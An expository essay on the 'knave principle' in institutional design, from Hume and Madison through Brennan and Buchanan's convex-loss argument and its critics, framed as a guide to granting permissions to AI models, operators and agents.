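# The knave principle in institutional design and its use for AI permissions

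## The maxim in Hume and Madison

The knave principle is the maxim that people who design institutions should write the rules as if every officeholder served only private interest, whether or not most do. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the maxim its best-known form in 1741, and James Madison built a related argument into his defence of the United States Constitution in 1788. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan revived Hume's version around 1980. Experimenters have since tested whether rules written for knaves make decent people behave worse.

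The maxim concerns a choice faced by anyone who gives another party the power to act, which is whether to write rules for the holder they expect or for the worst holder they might get. A bank can plan for the clerks it believes it has hired, nearly all of whom will never steal, or for the one who would. Planning for honest clerks is cheaper and more pleasant, because safeguards against theft are a burden every day but are useful only on the rare day when a thief turns up.

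AI developers, and the governments that oversee them, now make many grants of this kind. A *permission* is a grant that lets a person, organisation or AI model do something, such as use a model, reach the internet or run code. The holder may be a model or an *operator*, the person or organisation that deploys a model and directs its work. A company that develops models holds the larger power to decide who may use them and for what. A government may hold the power to inspect a model, delay its release or use it for its own purposes. A holder can also make further grants, as when a company lets an operator use a model and the operator then sets an *agent* to work. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions over many steps and does not only answer questions. The operator and the agent each have *delegated authority*, which is power that one party gives another to use with some discretion.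 That discretion makes the grant useful, but it also makes the holder's motives matter.

Hume's *knave* is self-interested and responds to incentives. He steals when he gains by it and stops when he does not, unlike someone determined to do harm whatever the consequences to himself. A *check by interest* can therefore restrain him. It makes good conduct benefit the person or body it restrains, as when a contractor forfeits a deposit for bad work. A *limit on ability* removes the power to do harm, whatever the holder wants. For example, a clerk without a key cannot empty the vault.

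In computer security, the principle of *least privilege* is that each user or program should get only the access its task needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the principle its classic statement in 1975, mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors. Applying it doesn't require judging anyone's character. An agent asked to summarise a folder of reports would be allowed to read that folder but not to delete files or send email, whether the agent was careless or hostile.

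*Screening* means choosing who may hold a permission before granting it. *Crowding out* is the weakening of moral motives by rewards, penalties or controls, and it counts as a drawback of safeguards. *Convex loss* is harm that grows faster than the misconduct causing it. If harm rises with the square of misconduct, doubling the misconduct quadruples the harm, and one very bad holder can do more harm than many slightly bad ones.

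### Hume's argument

Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament*, presents the maxim as one that political writers already accept. The maxim is that anyone designing a government and its checks should assume every man is a knave who acts only from private interest. Hume adds that "by this interest we must govern him", and so make him work for the public good despite his avarice and ambition. Citizens who neglect this have no security except the good will of their rulers, which Hume counts as no security at all.

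Hume proposes to "govern" the knave, not to restrain him. The designer arranges pay, rank and prospects so that the knave's selfish choice is also the useful one. Hume wanted constitutions that would work with people as they are. Elsewhere in the *Essays Moral, Political and Literary*, he called plans of government that assume a great reformation in manners "plainly imaginary", and gave Plato's *Republic* and Thomas More's *Utopia* as examples.

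Hume did not think that people are knaves. He concedes that the maxim is "false in fact" and finds it somewhat strange that it should still be true in politics. He gives two explanations, both about people acting in groups.

One of Hume's arguments is about honour. He observes that people behave more honestly in private life than in public life, and will go to greater lengths for a party than for themselves alone. Honour restrains a person acting alone, but it loses most of its force within a party, because a member who does something shabby for the common cause can count on his own side's approval and soon learns to despise the other side's complaints. *Are Two Knaves Better than One* (Farrant and Paganelli, 2005) restates the argument in the terms of modern economics. A person cares about income and reputation. In a private bargain the cheated partner knows who cheated him, so the cheat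 bears the whole loss of reputation. In a party of *n* members the blame falls on the party, and each member bears only about 1/*n* of the loss. Suppose that a dishonest vote would gain a member 10 units and lose him 100 units of esteem if he bore all the blame. He would refuse if he were acting alone, but in a party of 200 his share of the loss is half a unit, so he votes for it.

The translation accounts for a loss of reputation spread thinly over many people, but it omits the applause that Hume's party man receives from his friends. A faction can reduce each member's share of the blame, and it can also change what its members regard as honourable.

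Hume's other explanation is about voting. An assembly acts as its majority decides, so if self-interest moves the majority, the whole body behaves as though it had no public-spirited member. In a chamber of 100, a bloc of 51 selfish members produces the same decisions as 100 selfish members would. But by the same arithmetic, an honest bloc of 51 would outvote 49 knaves. The voting rule therefore explains why a few honest members give no protection, but not why the honest should be few. Hume asserts in a parenthesis that self-interest will always influence the majority, and he offers no separate argument for this, so he has to rely on his earlier claim about honour in parties.

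### The House of Commons

Hume derives from the maxim a test for any constitution that divides power. He examines the separate interest of each assembly and each order of men. He calls the government "wise and happy" if the division of power makes each of these interests agree with the public's, and expects faction, disorder and tyranny if it does not. He then applies the test to Britain, whose constitution seems certain to fail it.

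Hume argues that the House of Commons could take control of the whole government. The king may refuse his assent to a bill, but in practice whatever the two houses vote becomes law. The Crown's main strength is its executive power, which is immensely expensive to exercise, and only the Commons can grant money. The Commons could therefore take the Crown's powers one after another by attaching conditions to every grant, and could time its refusals to distress the government without giving foreign powers an advantage. The House of Lords could not prevent this, because it depends on the Crown's support. Hume imagines that Cicero or Tacitus, shown such a design, would have said that an order of men able to swallow up the rest will certainly do it, yet the Commons had not done so.

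Hume's solution is that "the interest of the body is here restrained by that of the individuals". Most members of the house would lose by usurpation, even though the house as a body would gain. The Crown has many offices and honours to give, so members who hope for them have a reason to vote with it. Opponents called this corruption and dependence. Hume doesn't dispute the name, but maintains that some degree of it is inseparable from the constitution and necessary to its survival. In a note he distinguishes the influence of offices and honours, which he defends, from private bribery, which he calls infamous.

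Some invented figures show why the device can work cheaply. Suppose the Crown's powers are worth £1,000,000 to a house of 500 members, or £2,000 each. A member who holds the deciding vote will prefer an office worth £3,000 to his share. A member whose vote decides nothing has even less reason to refuse the office, since refusing would not help the house take the powers. The Crown needs 251 votes, so it can defeat the £1,000,000 scheme with offices worth £753,000. Farrant and Paganelli compare the members' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would gain if they all cooperated. The dilemma usually explains why a group fails to secure something good, but in Hume's case it keeps the group from securing something bad.

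Farrant and Paganelli read Hume as relying on knavery alone, at every level up to the constitution. Most of the essay supports this reading, but one clause does not. Hume writes that the Crown will always command the house "when assisted by the honest and disinterested part". In the invented house, 150 members who opposed usurpation on principle would reduce the number of offices the Crown needs for a majority from 251 to 101. His working example thus relies on both patronage and principle, whereas a designer who took the maxim literally would have to provide offices for all 251 members of the majority.

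The case that Hume applied the maxim throughout is stronger when it comes to the origin of the rules. Because the maxim is addressed to designers, it raises the question of who will suppose the designer a knave. Farrant and Paganelli answer on Hume's behalf that the British constitution had no designer. It grew out of centuries of bargaining between rival parties, each of which kept the others from writing the rules to suit themselves. They quote Hume's warning that anyone strong enough to dismantle and rebuild the constitution would already be an absolute monarch, and his example is Oliver Cromwell.

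In Hume's example, only self-interest checks the House of Commons. The Commons keeps all its powers, including the power to deny the government money, which it may have good reason to use. It is restrained because the crown has offices to give and members want them. If there are too few offices, the Commons takes all the power, but too many would give the king control of the Commons. Hume notes that if members had no property except by the king's gift, the king would command their votes and become absolute. He therefore blames the country party, which opposed court patronage, for attacking every degree of dependence on the crown when it should have asked which degree was safe.

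Hume doubts that anyone can fix that degree, and his reason extends the argument from groups to single officeholders. The Crown's power always rests with one person, a king or a minister, and people differ in ambition, ability, courage, popularity and fortune. A power "too great in one hand" may be too little in another. Large assemblies have about the same capacity and virtue as one another, so checks among them operate more regularly. Neither of his earlier explanations applies to a single holder, who cannot hide in a party and whom nobody outvotes. That holder is dangerous because nobody can be sure who will come next. Even if most occupants are decent, a permission that suits the present one may suit the successor badly.

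### Machiavelli's wicked men and Kant's devils

Hume did not name his "political writers", but the most famous of them, Machiavelli, wrote two centuries earlier. In *Discourses on the first Ten (Books) of Titus Livius*, he tells anyone who founds a republic and gives it laws "to presuppose that all men are bad". His example is Rome after it expelled its kings, the Tarquins. The nobles treated the common people gently while they feared that the Tarquins might return and win the people over. Once the Tarquins were dead, the nobles dropped the pretence, and after much disorder Rome created the tribunes, magistrates whose job was to protect the people. Machiavelli did not take the nobles' earlier gentleness as evidence of good character, because they had lacked a safe occasion to behave otherwise.

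Bowles (2014), in *Nicolò Machiavelli and the Origins of Mechanism Design*, traces a line from this advice to modern economics through Bernard Mandeville, Hume and Jeremy Bentham. Mandeville's *Fable of the Bees* credited a skilful politician with turning private vices into public benefits, and Bentham wanted the law to make it each man's interest to do his duty. Bowles contrasts this tradition with Aristotle, who held that legislators make citizens good by forming their habits. He also argues that these writers never believed people were thoroughly selfish. Machiavelli himself wrote that men very rarely know how to be altogether bad or altogether good. They assumed selfishness as a precaution for dealings among large numbers of strangers, where ethics alone seemed too weak to rely on. Bowles is a critic of the tradition, so his defence of its founders on this point deserves some weight.

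Machiavelli's precaution is harsher than Hume's. A founder who presupposes malice must expect some people to do harm for its own sake, and no salary or honour will reliably stop them. Hume's knave acts out of self-interest, so whoever controls what he wants can steer his behaviour.

Kant, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), seems to go further than Hume or Madison. He argued that even a nation of devils could solve the problem of setting up a state, provided they had understanding. Each devil needs general laws for his own preservation but is secretly inclined to exempt himself from them. A good constitution sets these inclinations against one another, so that in public the devils behave as if they had no evil intentions. The argument depends mostly on the devils having understanding. They calculate and want to survive, which makes them knaves in Hume's sense. The argument doesn't cover a devil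 who would accept his own ruin in order to ruin others.

### Hamilton and the question of offices

American readers knew Hume's essays well. He was the fourth most-cited secular author in America between 1760 and 1800, according to the National Constitution Center's introduction to his *Essays*. The introduction also identifies him as the source of Alexander Hamilton's remark that "every man must be supposed a knave". Hamilton copied out most of Hume's first two paragraphs in a 1775 pamphlet against Parliament's claim to legislate for the American colonies.

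Hamilton put Hume's maxim to a new use. He argued that British voters can restrain a member of the Commons because he owes them gratitude, wants them to re-elect him, and must live under the laws he makes. A colonist in New York has none of these checks on him. The member's interest may even run against the colonist's, because a tax on America lightens the burden at home. Hume had asked whether a check by interest was strong enough, and Hamilton added the objection that it protects only the people whose favour the officeholder needs and can leave everyone else worse off.

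Twelve years later, the delegates drafting the Constitution in Philadelphia argued over the device that Hume had praised. A draft resolution barred members of the lower house from other offices during their term and for a year afterwards. On 22 June 1787, Nathaniel Gorham of Massachusetts moved to loosen the ban. The *Records of the Federal Convention* contain two sets of notes on the debate, one by Madison and one by Robert Yates of New York.

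George Mason of Virginia and Pierce Butler of South Carolina defended the ban by pointing to Britain. Butler said that men entered Parliament to get offices for themselves and their friends, and that this had ruined the government. Mason wanted to shut the door against corruption and called the clause a cornerstone of liberty. Hamilton opposed the ban and cited Hume, whom he called one of the ablest politicians. Hume, he said, had judged the Crown's influence an essential part of the weight that kept the constitution in balance. "We must take man as we find him", Hamilton told the delegates, and anyone who expects a man to serve the public must engage his passions. By "influence" he meant what Hume meant. Four days earlier, in a speech Madison also recorded, Hamilton had distinguished corruption from the regular honours and emoluments that attach people to a government.

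Both camps in the *Records* assumed that legislators would follow their own interest, but Mason wanted to remove the temptation, while Hamilton wanted to keep it and put it to good use. The knave principle alone is not enough to choose between them, because it is an assumption about how the holder of power will behave, and is consistent with either rewarding him or shutting him out.

James Wilson of Pennsylvania raised a different objection. He warned that disqualifying good men from office would leave the places to the dependent and the avaricious, who desire them most. If he was right, a rule written for knaves could raise the proportion of knaves among those it governs. His only evidence was his sense of how people choose careers, though he could point to the awkward case of a war in which the best commanders sat in the legislature.

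Gorham's motion failed on a tie, with four states in favour, four against and three divided. The Constitution adopted two narrower proposals from the same debate. Madison had suggested barring members only from offices that the legislature created, or made more lucrative, while they sat in it. Hamilton would accept only a requirement that members give up any other office on taking their seats. An American legislator may therefore leave Congress for an existing office, but not for one created during his current term. He also cannot hold executive office while he sits in Congress, whereas the Crown had used such offices to steady the Commons.

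### Ambition against ambition

*Federalist 51*, published on 8 February 1788, explains what was to keep the American government steady. It appeared under the pen name Publius, which Hamilton, Madison and John Jay shared in their newspaper essays supporting ratification of the Constitution, and historians generally credit it to Madison. It begins by arguing that written rules assigning each branch its powers have proved inadequate, so the internal structure of the government must keep the legislature, the executive and the judiciary in their places.

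Publius holds that each department should have a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others and depend on the others as little as possible for their pay. He makes an exception for judges, because their work demands unusual qualifications that the method of choosing them should put first, and because judges with permanent tenure soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them.

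Independence alone would not stop one department from absorbing the rest. Madison's main safeguard is to give those who run each department "the necessary constitutional means and personal motives" to resist encroachment. Both are needed, because a president with a strong veto will not use it to protect his office if he has no wish to quarrel with Congress, and one eager to defend his office can only protest if he has no veto. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition" by tying each officeholder's interest to the constitutional rights of his office. A president who values his own importance will then resist a Congress that tries to shrink the presidency, even if he does not care about the separation of powers.

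Publius sees that the power to resist can itself be misused. A president with an absolute veto, which looks like the executive's natural weapon, might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might use it treacherously on extraordinary ones. The Constitution gives him a veto that two-thirds of both houses can override. Publius also hopes that a link between the president and the Senate, the weaker branch of the legislature, will lead senators to support the president's rights without abandoning their own. Because the legislature predominates in any republic, the Constitution splits it into two chambers, elected in different ways, and strengthens the executive.

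*Federalist 51* reverses the mechanism in Hume's essay. Hume's Commons stays within bounds because private interest draws members away from their own chamber and towards the Crown. In *Federalist 51*, private interest ties officeholders to their own department so that they will fight for it, and the department is kept in check by another of comparable strength. British patronage would break this scheme, because a legislator who depends on the executive for income has lost the motive to resist it. Hume's method works only if whoever pays the members has limited ambitions, while Madison's requires rivals who are roughly matched and do not collude.

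The two also differ in how much they assume. Publius observes that angels would need no government and that angelic rulers would need no controls. Saying that rulers are not angels is a much weaker claim than saying that every one of them is a knave. He describes the policy as "supplying, by opposite and rival interests, the defect of better motives", which leaves room for better motives where they exist. He treats dependence on the people as the primary control and the rivalry of departments as one of the "auxiliary precautions" that experience has shown to be necessary.

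### Virtue, selection and the error of universal venality

Madison and Hamilton said more about those better motives in other Federalist papers, usually in reply to critics who used the suspicion of officeholders to argue against the Constitution. These critics asked why anyone should create such powerful offices if rulers are knaves.

In *Federalist 55*, Madison answered that human nature contains enough depravity to require some distrust, and enough other qualities to justify some confidence. He added that republican government depends on those better qualities more than any other form does. If people were as bad as the critics claimed, they would lack the virtue for self-government, and only despotism could keep them from destroying one another. Seven years later, Kant held that even devils could manage a state if they were intelligent, whereas Madison denied that a republic could work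 with such people as its voters.

Under the Constitution the president nominates judges, ambassadors and other officers, but the Senate must consent. Critics who shared this suspicion feared that the president would use nominations to buy the Senate's compliance. Hamilton replied in *Federalist, no. 76* (1788) that supposing universal venality is "little less an error in political reasoning" than supposing that everyone is upright. He argued that the practice of delegating power implies some virtue and honour among mankind, because nobody would delegate anything to people who had none. His evidence was Hume's example, the House of Commons. He admitted that it was venal to a considerable extent, but said that a large proportion of independent and public-spirited members had always carried weight there, and that the house often overruled the monarch's wishes about men and measures.

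Hume held that universal knavery was false in fact but true in politics. Hamilton, who had copied out that sentence in 1775, later called it an error in politics too. He was arguing as an advocate each time, and in June 1787 he had told the delegates that their great error was to think mankind more honest than they are. In both the 1787 speech and the later argument, he held that the power to fill offices is a useful instrument of government and that fear of corruption should not destroy it. Hamilton also did not rely only on the senators' probity. Immediately after praising it, he cited the clauses that bar sitting members from newly created offices and officeholders from Congress. Those clauses apply even if a president and a senator are both willing to ignore them.

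Hamilton also relied on reputation, and he agreed with Hume that it restrains groups less than individuals. He argued that one man with sole responsibility for an appointment feels a livelier sense of duty than an assembly does, because an assembly trades favours and no member answers for the result. The Senate's power to reject a nominee adds publicity. A president would be "both ashamed and afraid" to put forward a crony before a body whose opinion shapes the public's. This check did not depend on the president having a conscience, since fear could restrain one who felt no shame.

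Madison explains most fully how virtue and precaution fit together in *The Federalist 57* (1788), which answers the charge that the House of Representatives would sacrifice the many to the few. He writes that every constitution should aim first to obtain rulers with the most wisdom to discern the common good and the most virtue to pursue it. It should then take the most effective precautions "for keeping them virtuous" while they hold office. Madison puts screening before checks, and he gives the checks a more hopeful purpose than Hume did, which is to preserve the good character that rulers bring to office.

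Madison then lists five safeguards on representatives' conduct. Voters will tend to choose people of some merit. Representatives will feel at least a temporary affection for the people who honoured them. Pride and vanity will attach them to a system that gives them distinction, and most can hope to gain more by keeping the people's favour than by subverting the people's authority. Frequent elections will remind them that their power ends soon and that voters will review how they used it. Finally, any law they make will bind them and their friends along with everyone else.

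Madison gives frequent elections the most weight of the five ties, saying that without them the others would be "very insufficient". Although he lists merit and gratitude first, he relies mainly on the people's power to take the office back. Withdrawing power at a fixed date has an advantage over punishing misconduct, because nobody has to prove misconduct first. Its weakness is delay, since a representative has two years to do whatever the office allows, and the next election undoes only the harm that a new House can reverse.

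Madison himself points out a gap in the fifth security, which is that the House might write laws that exempt its own members. To prevent this, he relies on the genius of the whole system, the nature of just laws, and above all the vigilant spirit of the American people. If that spirit ever declines so far that the people tolerate a law that binds them and not the legislature, he writes, they will be ready to tolerate "any thing but liberty". He proposes no further safeguard for that case.

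## The monopoly example and the case for assuming the worst

Madison advised constitution-makers to look for virtuous rulers first and to take precautions second. In *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, chapter 4 of *The Reason of Rules*, Brennan and Buchanan (1985) argue that designers should write the precautions as if the search had failed, even when they believe it succeeded. They model the officeholder as *homo economicus*, the purely self-interested person of economics textbooks. They call him a "useful fiction" and admit that real people are often better.

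They also explain why they do not base their case on observed conduct. People's behaviour depends partly on the institutions around them, so good behaviour under today's rules is poor evidence of how the same people would behave under looser ones. Machiavelli drew a similar lesson from the Roman nobles.

### The builder's contract

Suppose a householder must pay a builder a large sum in advance. She asks about the reputations of several builders and hires one she trusts. She may then pay a lawyer to draw up a contract. The lawyer knows nothing against the builder but will assume that he would defraud her if he got the chance, because the contract is meant to protect her if he cheats.

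Brennan and Buchanan claim only that anyone who writes a safeguard should write it to guard against a selfish holder. They leave open whether the contract is worth the lawyer's fee, since that depends on the costs. They find the same reasoning in Adam Smith's remark that we do not depend on the butcher's benevolence for our supper. The butcher may be benevolent, but in a market his customers get their supper even if he is not.

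Brennan and Buchanan also argue from symmetry, against economists who assumed selfish traders in the market and then called on a benevolent government to correct the results. An analyst who changes both the institution and the character of the people in it cannot tell which change made the difference, so he should apply the same model of behaviour to firms and ministries. They acknowledge that symmetry does not determine which model to use. An analyst could satisfy it by assuming that people are moderately decent everywhere.

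### The monopoly example

Their strongest reason for choosing a pessimistic model concerns the size of losses. In their example, a different monopolist supplies the same product in each of many towns. Half charge the profit-maximising price, while the rest, out of public spirit, charge the competitive price. The best single prediction of the price in any town is halfway between the two, but an economist who used it to estimate the harm done by monopoly would get the wrong answer.

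Some invented figures show why. Suppose that the product costs £20 to make, that 80 people in each town would buy it at that price, and that one buyer drops out for every £1 added. A firm that fully exploits its position charges £60 and sells 40, so 40 sales are lost. Those lost buyers would have paid between £20 and £60, so each sale would have created £20 of value on average, and the town loses £800. At the halfway price of £40, only 20 sales are lost, worth £10 each on average, and the loss is £200, a quarter of the maximum. But half the firms charge £60 and the other half charge £20, which causes no loss, so the average loss is £400, half the maximum.

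The two figures differ because loss grows with the square of the distance from the ideal output. A firm that doubles its shortfall doubles both the number of lost sales and their average value. The loss is ½*b*(*q* − *c*)², where *q* is the firm's output, *c* is the competitive output and *b* is the steepness of the demand curve. Because this loss is convex, a person who behaves worse than average does more harm than a person who is better by the same amount does good. Citizens will therefore choose rules as if they disliked risk, even if they don't dislike risk itself. Brennan and Buchanan call this "quasi-risk aversion".

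### How far towards the worst case

The formula implies a general rule about what conduct to plan for. Suppose misconduct ranges from 0, for a harmless holder, to 1, for a full knave who causes a loss of *L*. If loss grows with the square of misconduct, conduct *x* causes a loss of *x*²*L*. If a share *p* of holders are full knaves and the rest are harmless, the average loss is *pL*. The single level of conduct that would produce this loss satisfies *x*²*L* = *pL*, so *x* = √*p*.

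When half the holders are knaves, the conduct to plan for is 0.71. In the monopoly example, a firm behaving this way sells about 52 units, compared with 60 at the halfway price and 40 under full exploitation. When one holder in a hundred is a knave, the conduct to plan for is 0.1, which is ten times the average of 0.01 but only a tenth of the way to full knavery.

Convex loss thus moves the assumption towards the worst case, but not all the way. When *p* is 0.01, a designer who plans for average conduct underestimates the true loss by a factor of 100, and one who takes Hume's maxim literally overestimates it by the same factor. Brennan and Buchanan conclude that "something reasonably close" to the profit-maximising monopolist may be justified. This is fair for their example, in which half the firms are knaves, but it does not follow when knaves are rare.

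The conduct to plan for also depends on how sharply the loss curves. If loss grew with the cube of misconduct, the conduct to plan for at *p* = 0.01 would be 0.22. If loss grew only in proportion to misconduct, average conduct would be the right guide. Some harms curve the other way. The first leak of a secret may do most of the damage, with later leaks adding little, so a designer who planned for average conduct would overestimate the loss. Brennan and Buchanan derive their curve from the demand for ordinary goods and extend it to government on the assumption that people value rules for the goods and services they help to provide. That is a reasonable starting point, but a designer still needs to find out how loss rises with misconduct for the power in question.

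### What the restriction costs

Restrictions also stop useful actions. Brennan and Buchanan give the example of a proposed amendment to the US Constitution, much discussed in the early 1980s, that would have required a balanced federal budget. It would have stopped politicians from running deficits to win elections, but it might also have stopped far-sighted ones from steadying the economy in a slump. The square-root rule estimates only the harm that a restriction might prevent. A designer has to weigh that harm against the loss of useful actions, which affects honest holders as well as the rest.

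In this example with invented figures, restricting a permission loses 5 units of value but prevents a loss of 1,000 if the holder is a knave. The restriction is worthwhile if the chance of abuse is above 0.5% (5 divided by 1,000). At 1%, it prevents an average loss of 10 per permission, and at 0.1%, only 1. The table adds the estimates two mistaken designers would make, assuming that loss grows with the square of misconduct.

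| Chance of abuse | Loss expected by a designer who plans for average conduct | True average loss | Loss expected by a designer who assumes a knave | Cost of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 5 |

Each designer makes the same choice in both rows. The one who plans for average conduct rejects the restriction, which is a mistake at 1%, and the one who assumes a knave adopts it, which is a mistake at 0.1%. At 0.1%, the second designer would spend 5,000 over 1,000 permissions to prevent a single loss of 1,000, and he would still have adopted the restriction if it had cost nearly 200 times as much.

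In *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, a chapter of his book *The Constitution of Risk* (2014), the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule concludes from similar reasoning that the best achievable amount of official abuse is greater than zero. He finds the same view in *Federalist 41*, where Madison wrote that every power to advance the public happiness "involves a discretion which may be misapplied and abused".

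Vermeule also describes precautions that may increase the danger they are meant to reduce. The Antifederalists, who opposed the Constitution, wanted to ban standing armies in peacetime because a ruler might use one to make himself a despot. Hamilton replied that an undefended country would invite invasion, and that a foreign conqueror could destroy liberty too. If he was right, the ban created another chance of the same disaster, which is worse than a small fixed loss like the 5 in the table.

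### When to assume the worst outright

The break-even calculation requires a finite loss and a rough estimate of the chance of abuse. A designer who lacks either has more reason to ignore the odds and write the rule for the worst possible holder.

If the possible harm has no upper limit, the expected loss exceeds any fixed loss, however small the chance of abuse. Irreversible harm is a different problem because the designer cannot correct the rule afterwards. After an ordinary abuse, the designer can withdraw the permission and tighten the rule for the next holder. But some abuses prevent their own correction, as Vermeule notes in setting out the case for precaution. A ruler who has captured the courts and the army will not submit to the next election. In such cases the designer cannot start with a loose rule and learn from experience, because the first abuse leaves no chance to tighten it.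 Environmental law has a similar trigger for precaution in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes as covering "serious or irreversible damage". Irreversibility alone is not enough, since a small loss may be worth risking even if nobody can undo it.

In the remaining case, which Vermeule considers in *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, designers have no justified estimate of how many potential officeholders are knaves. They may do best to follow the *maximin* rule, choosing the arrangement whose worst outcome is least bad, and so to assume that every officeholder will be bad. By contrast, he writes, designers who can estimate the odds need only give extra weight to the harm that bad officeholders do.

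Not knowing the odds is a weaker reason to assume the worst than it may seem. In the illustration above, the designer only needs to know whether the chance of abuse is above 0.5%, and a rough guess may settle that. Maximin also gives no guidance when both choices could end in disaster, as Hamilton said of standing armies. And people sometimes apply the worst-case rule even when they have an estimate. Vermeule cites US Vice President Dick Cheney, who said that a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon had to be treated as a certainty. Since Cheney had stated the odds, only the size of the harm could justify that policy.

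A designer who plans for the worst must assume someone worse than Hume's knave. Kornhauser (2002), in *Virtue and Self-Interest in the Design of Constitutional Institutions*, points out that an official who wants to hurt people would do more damage than a selfish one, and that an erratic official probably would too. Neither responds reliably to pay or penalties, so a rule designed for the worst case has to rely on limiting what officials can do.

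### Why the share of knaves can rise

The calculations so far treat the share of knaves as fixed. Brennan and Buchanan give reasons to think that it depends on the rules.

One reason to assume the worst is that bad conduct can drive out good, as bad money drives out good money in Gresham's law. Brennan and Buchanan take this idea from Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that honest people must suspect everyone because they cannot tell the wicked from the righteous. In their example, two people each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Cheating gains a person one dollar if the other cooperates and twenty dollars if the other cheats. Each also cares slightly about the other, valuing a dollar for the other person at ten cents. This mild good will is enough to make a person cooperate with someone he knows will cooperate, but not enough to make him risk being cheated. He cooperates with strangers only if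 he expects at least 90% of them to cooperate. If 15% of the population is selfish, the other 85% will therefore behave selfishly too.

Kornhauser doubts that selfishness drives out cooperation in general. In some simple models, cooperative behaviour survives among selfish people or even drives selfishness to extinction. In some models of markets, firms that maximise profit are certain to fail eventually while others have a chance of surviving for ever, contrary to the common claim among economists that markets eliminate firms that fail to maximise profit. The 90% threshold comes from the payoffs that Brennan and Buchanan chose. Their example does show how a safeguard can help decent people cooperate by limiting what a cheat can take from them. The research on crowding out suggests that safeguards can also discourage cooperation.

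Their other reason is that power attracts the people who want it most. If a government auctions a monopoly, the firm that plans to exploit it most fully expects the largest profit and will be among the highest bidders. Brennan and Buchanan expect political office to attract people in the same way, including people with moral projects whose plans for everyone else may be as unwelcome as theft.

This can change the result of a break-even calculation. Suppose one person in a thousand is a knave, but knaves are ten times as likely as other people to apply for a certain permission. Almost 1% of applicants will then be knaves. The restriction in the table would not be worth imposing on a cross-section of the public, but it is worth imposing on the people who actually apply.

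Screening might bring the share down again. In *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem* (2000), Brennan observes that the symmetry argument rules this out by assuming that officeholders are no better than anyone else. He also warns that selfish applicants have a strong incentive to pose as public-spirited. Kornhauser adds that an institution's design affects who joins it. A patronage system and a civil service recruit different people, so a designer who assumes knaves may end up with more of them. James Wilson had raised the same worry in Philadelphia about barring legislators from other offices.

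### Kornhauser's objection to a single selfish model

Kornhauser argues more broadly that designers should not predict a rule's effects with a theory of behaviour they believe is false. He rejects the symmetry argument because motives vary with institutions. Franciscans take vows of poverty, and their order presumably attracts people with different tastes from those who become Jesuits. An analyst who assumes the same motives everywhere will miss this effect of the rules he is comparing.

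Kornhauser describes one alternative, in which designers work out how a rule would perform under each plausible set of motives and weight the results by how likely each set is. In the monopoly example, they would average £800 and £0 to get £400, with no need to invent a firm that sells 52 units. Kornhauser does not dispute that designers should be averse to very bad outcomes, though he says the claim needs a defence. His method keeps what is sound in the convex-loss argument, because the average includes all the harm that the worst holders do.

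The choice of method matters most when the ranking of two rules depends on who lives under them. One rule may work better with selfish officials and another with public-spirited ones, and a designer who considers only selfish officials will never notice. Kornhauser uses several examples to argue that a rule that works for knaves can still do harm among honest people, contrary to the usual reply.

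In one example, a butcher gives meat away or sells it too cheaply. Prices then no longer reflect what the meat cost to produce, and the market may allocate resources badly. Another example, from work by Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein, concerns a panel of expert judges. If the judges care only about being on the winning side, no procedure can guarantee the best result. If they care only about reaching the correct decision, they may settle into a good or a bad pattern of voting. The best result is assured only when each judge wants the right answer and also wants the panel to accept her opinion. A procedure designed for purely selfish or purely virtuous judges would not account for this mix of motives.

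Kornhauser's example of plea bargaining is less clear. Two prisoners each get six months if both stay silent and three years if both confess. If only one confesses, he gets probation and the other gets five years. Selfish prisoners both confess. Prisoners who care only about each other both stay silent and serve six months, which Kornhauser counts as the institution performing better. By that measure, the rule does well among altruists, as defenders of knave-proof rules would predict. The example helps his case only from the prosecutor's point of view, because an offer that works by setting selfish prisoners against each other gets no confessions from altruistic ones.

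*Modeling the individual for constitutional choice* (Kogelmann 2015) goes further than Kornhauser, arguing that every existing defence of *homo economicus* in constitutional design fails, including the argument from increasing costs. But a designer can reject *homo economicus* and still accept the arithmetic of convex loss, which requires only that holders differ and that harm grows faster than misconduct.

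### Who guards the guardians

All these calculations assume that the restriction will work once written. Buchanan liked to compare such a restriction to a muzzle. He recalled asking Richard Musgrave, an economist with more faith in government, whether he would muzzle a pet tiger in case it bit someone. Musgrave said no, because he might want the tiger to eat the grass. Elsewhere, Brennan and Buchanan compared constitutional limits to railings at the edge of a cliff and to the fence or chain that keeps a dog at home.

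Farrant and Paganelli object that constitutional rules, unlike muzzles or fences, work only if people enforce them, and those people have interests of their own. They quote the economist Gordon Tullock, who wrote that whatever enforces the rules "is itself unbounded". Drafting the rules raises the same problem, because selfish drafters would write rules that benefit them rather than restrain them. Farrant and Paganelli conclude that Buchanan assumes knaves in everyday politics but needs angels to write and enforce the constitution. They find support in his own work. He says that reform requires citizens to adopt a "constitutional attitude", and he and Brennan hope for a "new civic religion" of scepticism about politics. Hume had dismissed plans of government that depended on such a reform of people's conduct.

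The problem is much older than Buchanan. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) traces it to the Roman poet Juvenal, who suggested that a husband gains nothing by having his wife guarded because he cannot trust the guards either. Hurwicz contrasts him with Plato, who had thought it absurd that a city's guardians should need oversight.

Part of Farrant and Paganelli's criticism can be included in the break-even calculation. If enforcers apply the restriction in the table only half the time, it averts half as much loss, and the break-even chance of abuse rises from 0.5% to 1%. But enforcement may fail just when it matters most, and a rule that works for 99 ordinary years but fails in a crisis in the hundredth gives little protection against the worst case. Vermeule describes how American judges have applied the idea that a president needs clear authority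 from Congress to act in an emergency. In a crisis they fear the consequences of blocking him, and they have often found "clear" authority in statutes that did not clearly grant it.

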